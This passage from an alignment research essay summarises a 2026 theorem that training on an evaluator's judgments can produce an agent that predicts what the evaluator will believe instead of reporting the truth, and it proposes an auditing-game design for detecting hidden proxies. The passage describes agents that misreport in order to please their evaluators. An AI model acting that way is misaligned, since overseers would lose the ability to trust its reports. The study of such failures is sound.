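In these games, someone knows the right answer, but in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider questions that the people training a system can't check. In one example, an agent learns from an engineer's evaluations to report whether computer code is correct. The engineer judges the training examples correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder code. An agent that reports what it believes would therefore perform as well in training as one that predicts the engineer's verdict, which is the proxy.

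Friedl and colleagues first prove a general result about such ambiguity. Suppose that two objectives have the same optimal policies under all the training conditions, but under some other conditions every optimal policy for the second does very badly on the first. A training method that may return any agent that performs optimally in training may then return one that pursues the second objective elsewhere. Their main theorem applies this to honesty. Even if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training, such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes under some other conditions. They also prove that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator. This last case is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization, because the feedback itself is wrong.

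The proofs assume that the agent's model of the world has the same variables as the real environment, that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, and that questions are only about the values of variables. The most important assumption in the main theorem is that training does not favor any agent over another that is equally capable under the training conditions. Real training does favor some agents, since all ten original CoinRun agents learned to run right. Favoring honest agents could avoid the problem, but favoring agents that rely on salient proxies could make it worse. The theorem shows that an agent that simulates its evaluator is possible, but it does not show how likely such an agent is.

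This limits methods such as DivDis. A person who can see the coin can say which hypothesis was meant. But if one head outputs the truth and the other predicts what the person will believe, the person's labels will favour the second whenever the two disagree.

The result doesn't rule out using evidence other than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could provide feedback. Better observation can also help. Astronomers had inferred that Neptune existed before Johann Galle confirmed it with a telescope in 1846. Likewise, a tool that proves whether code is correct would let the engineer label some of the harder examples.

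### A decisive test

The auditing games mostly use behaviours that researchers trained into models directly. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training may leave traces that make the behaviours easier to find. A decisive test would let proxies develop from correct feedback, as they do in goal misgeneralization. One team would create many training sets in which some ordinary feature always agreed with the target, and matching sets in which it varied freely. The team would train a model on each set, then use matched edits to check which models relied on the feature.

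A second team would receive the models and their training data, but it would get no distinguishing cases and would not be told how many models had a proxy. For each model, the team could name up to three suspected cues or report no proxy. The organizers would count missed proxies and false positives, and compare the results with those of a simple rule, such as always naming the three most salient features. They would also need proxies of varying difficulty. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the number of steps in a planted decision rule is a poor measure of how hard it is to find, because a single cue can sometimes reproduce most of a complicated rule's decisions.

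The number of clean models matters as much as the number with proxies. If searchers flagged none of 30 clean models, the false-alarm rate would probably be below 10%. Suppose instead that a method finds 60% of proxies but wrongly flags 20% of clean models. If one system in ten has a hidden proxy, only a quarter of the flagged systems will have one. Designers could still use the method if they could check each suspected cue with little effort, using a matched edit. Missed proxies would be a more serious problem, because designers would have no reason to test a cue that nobody had named.
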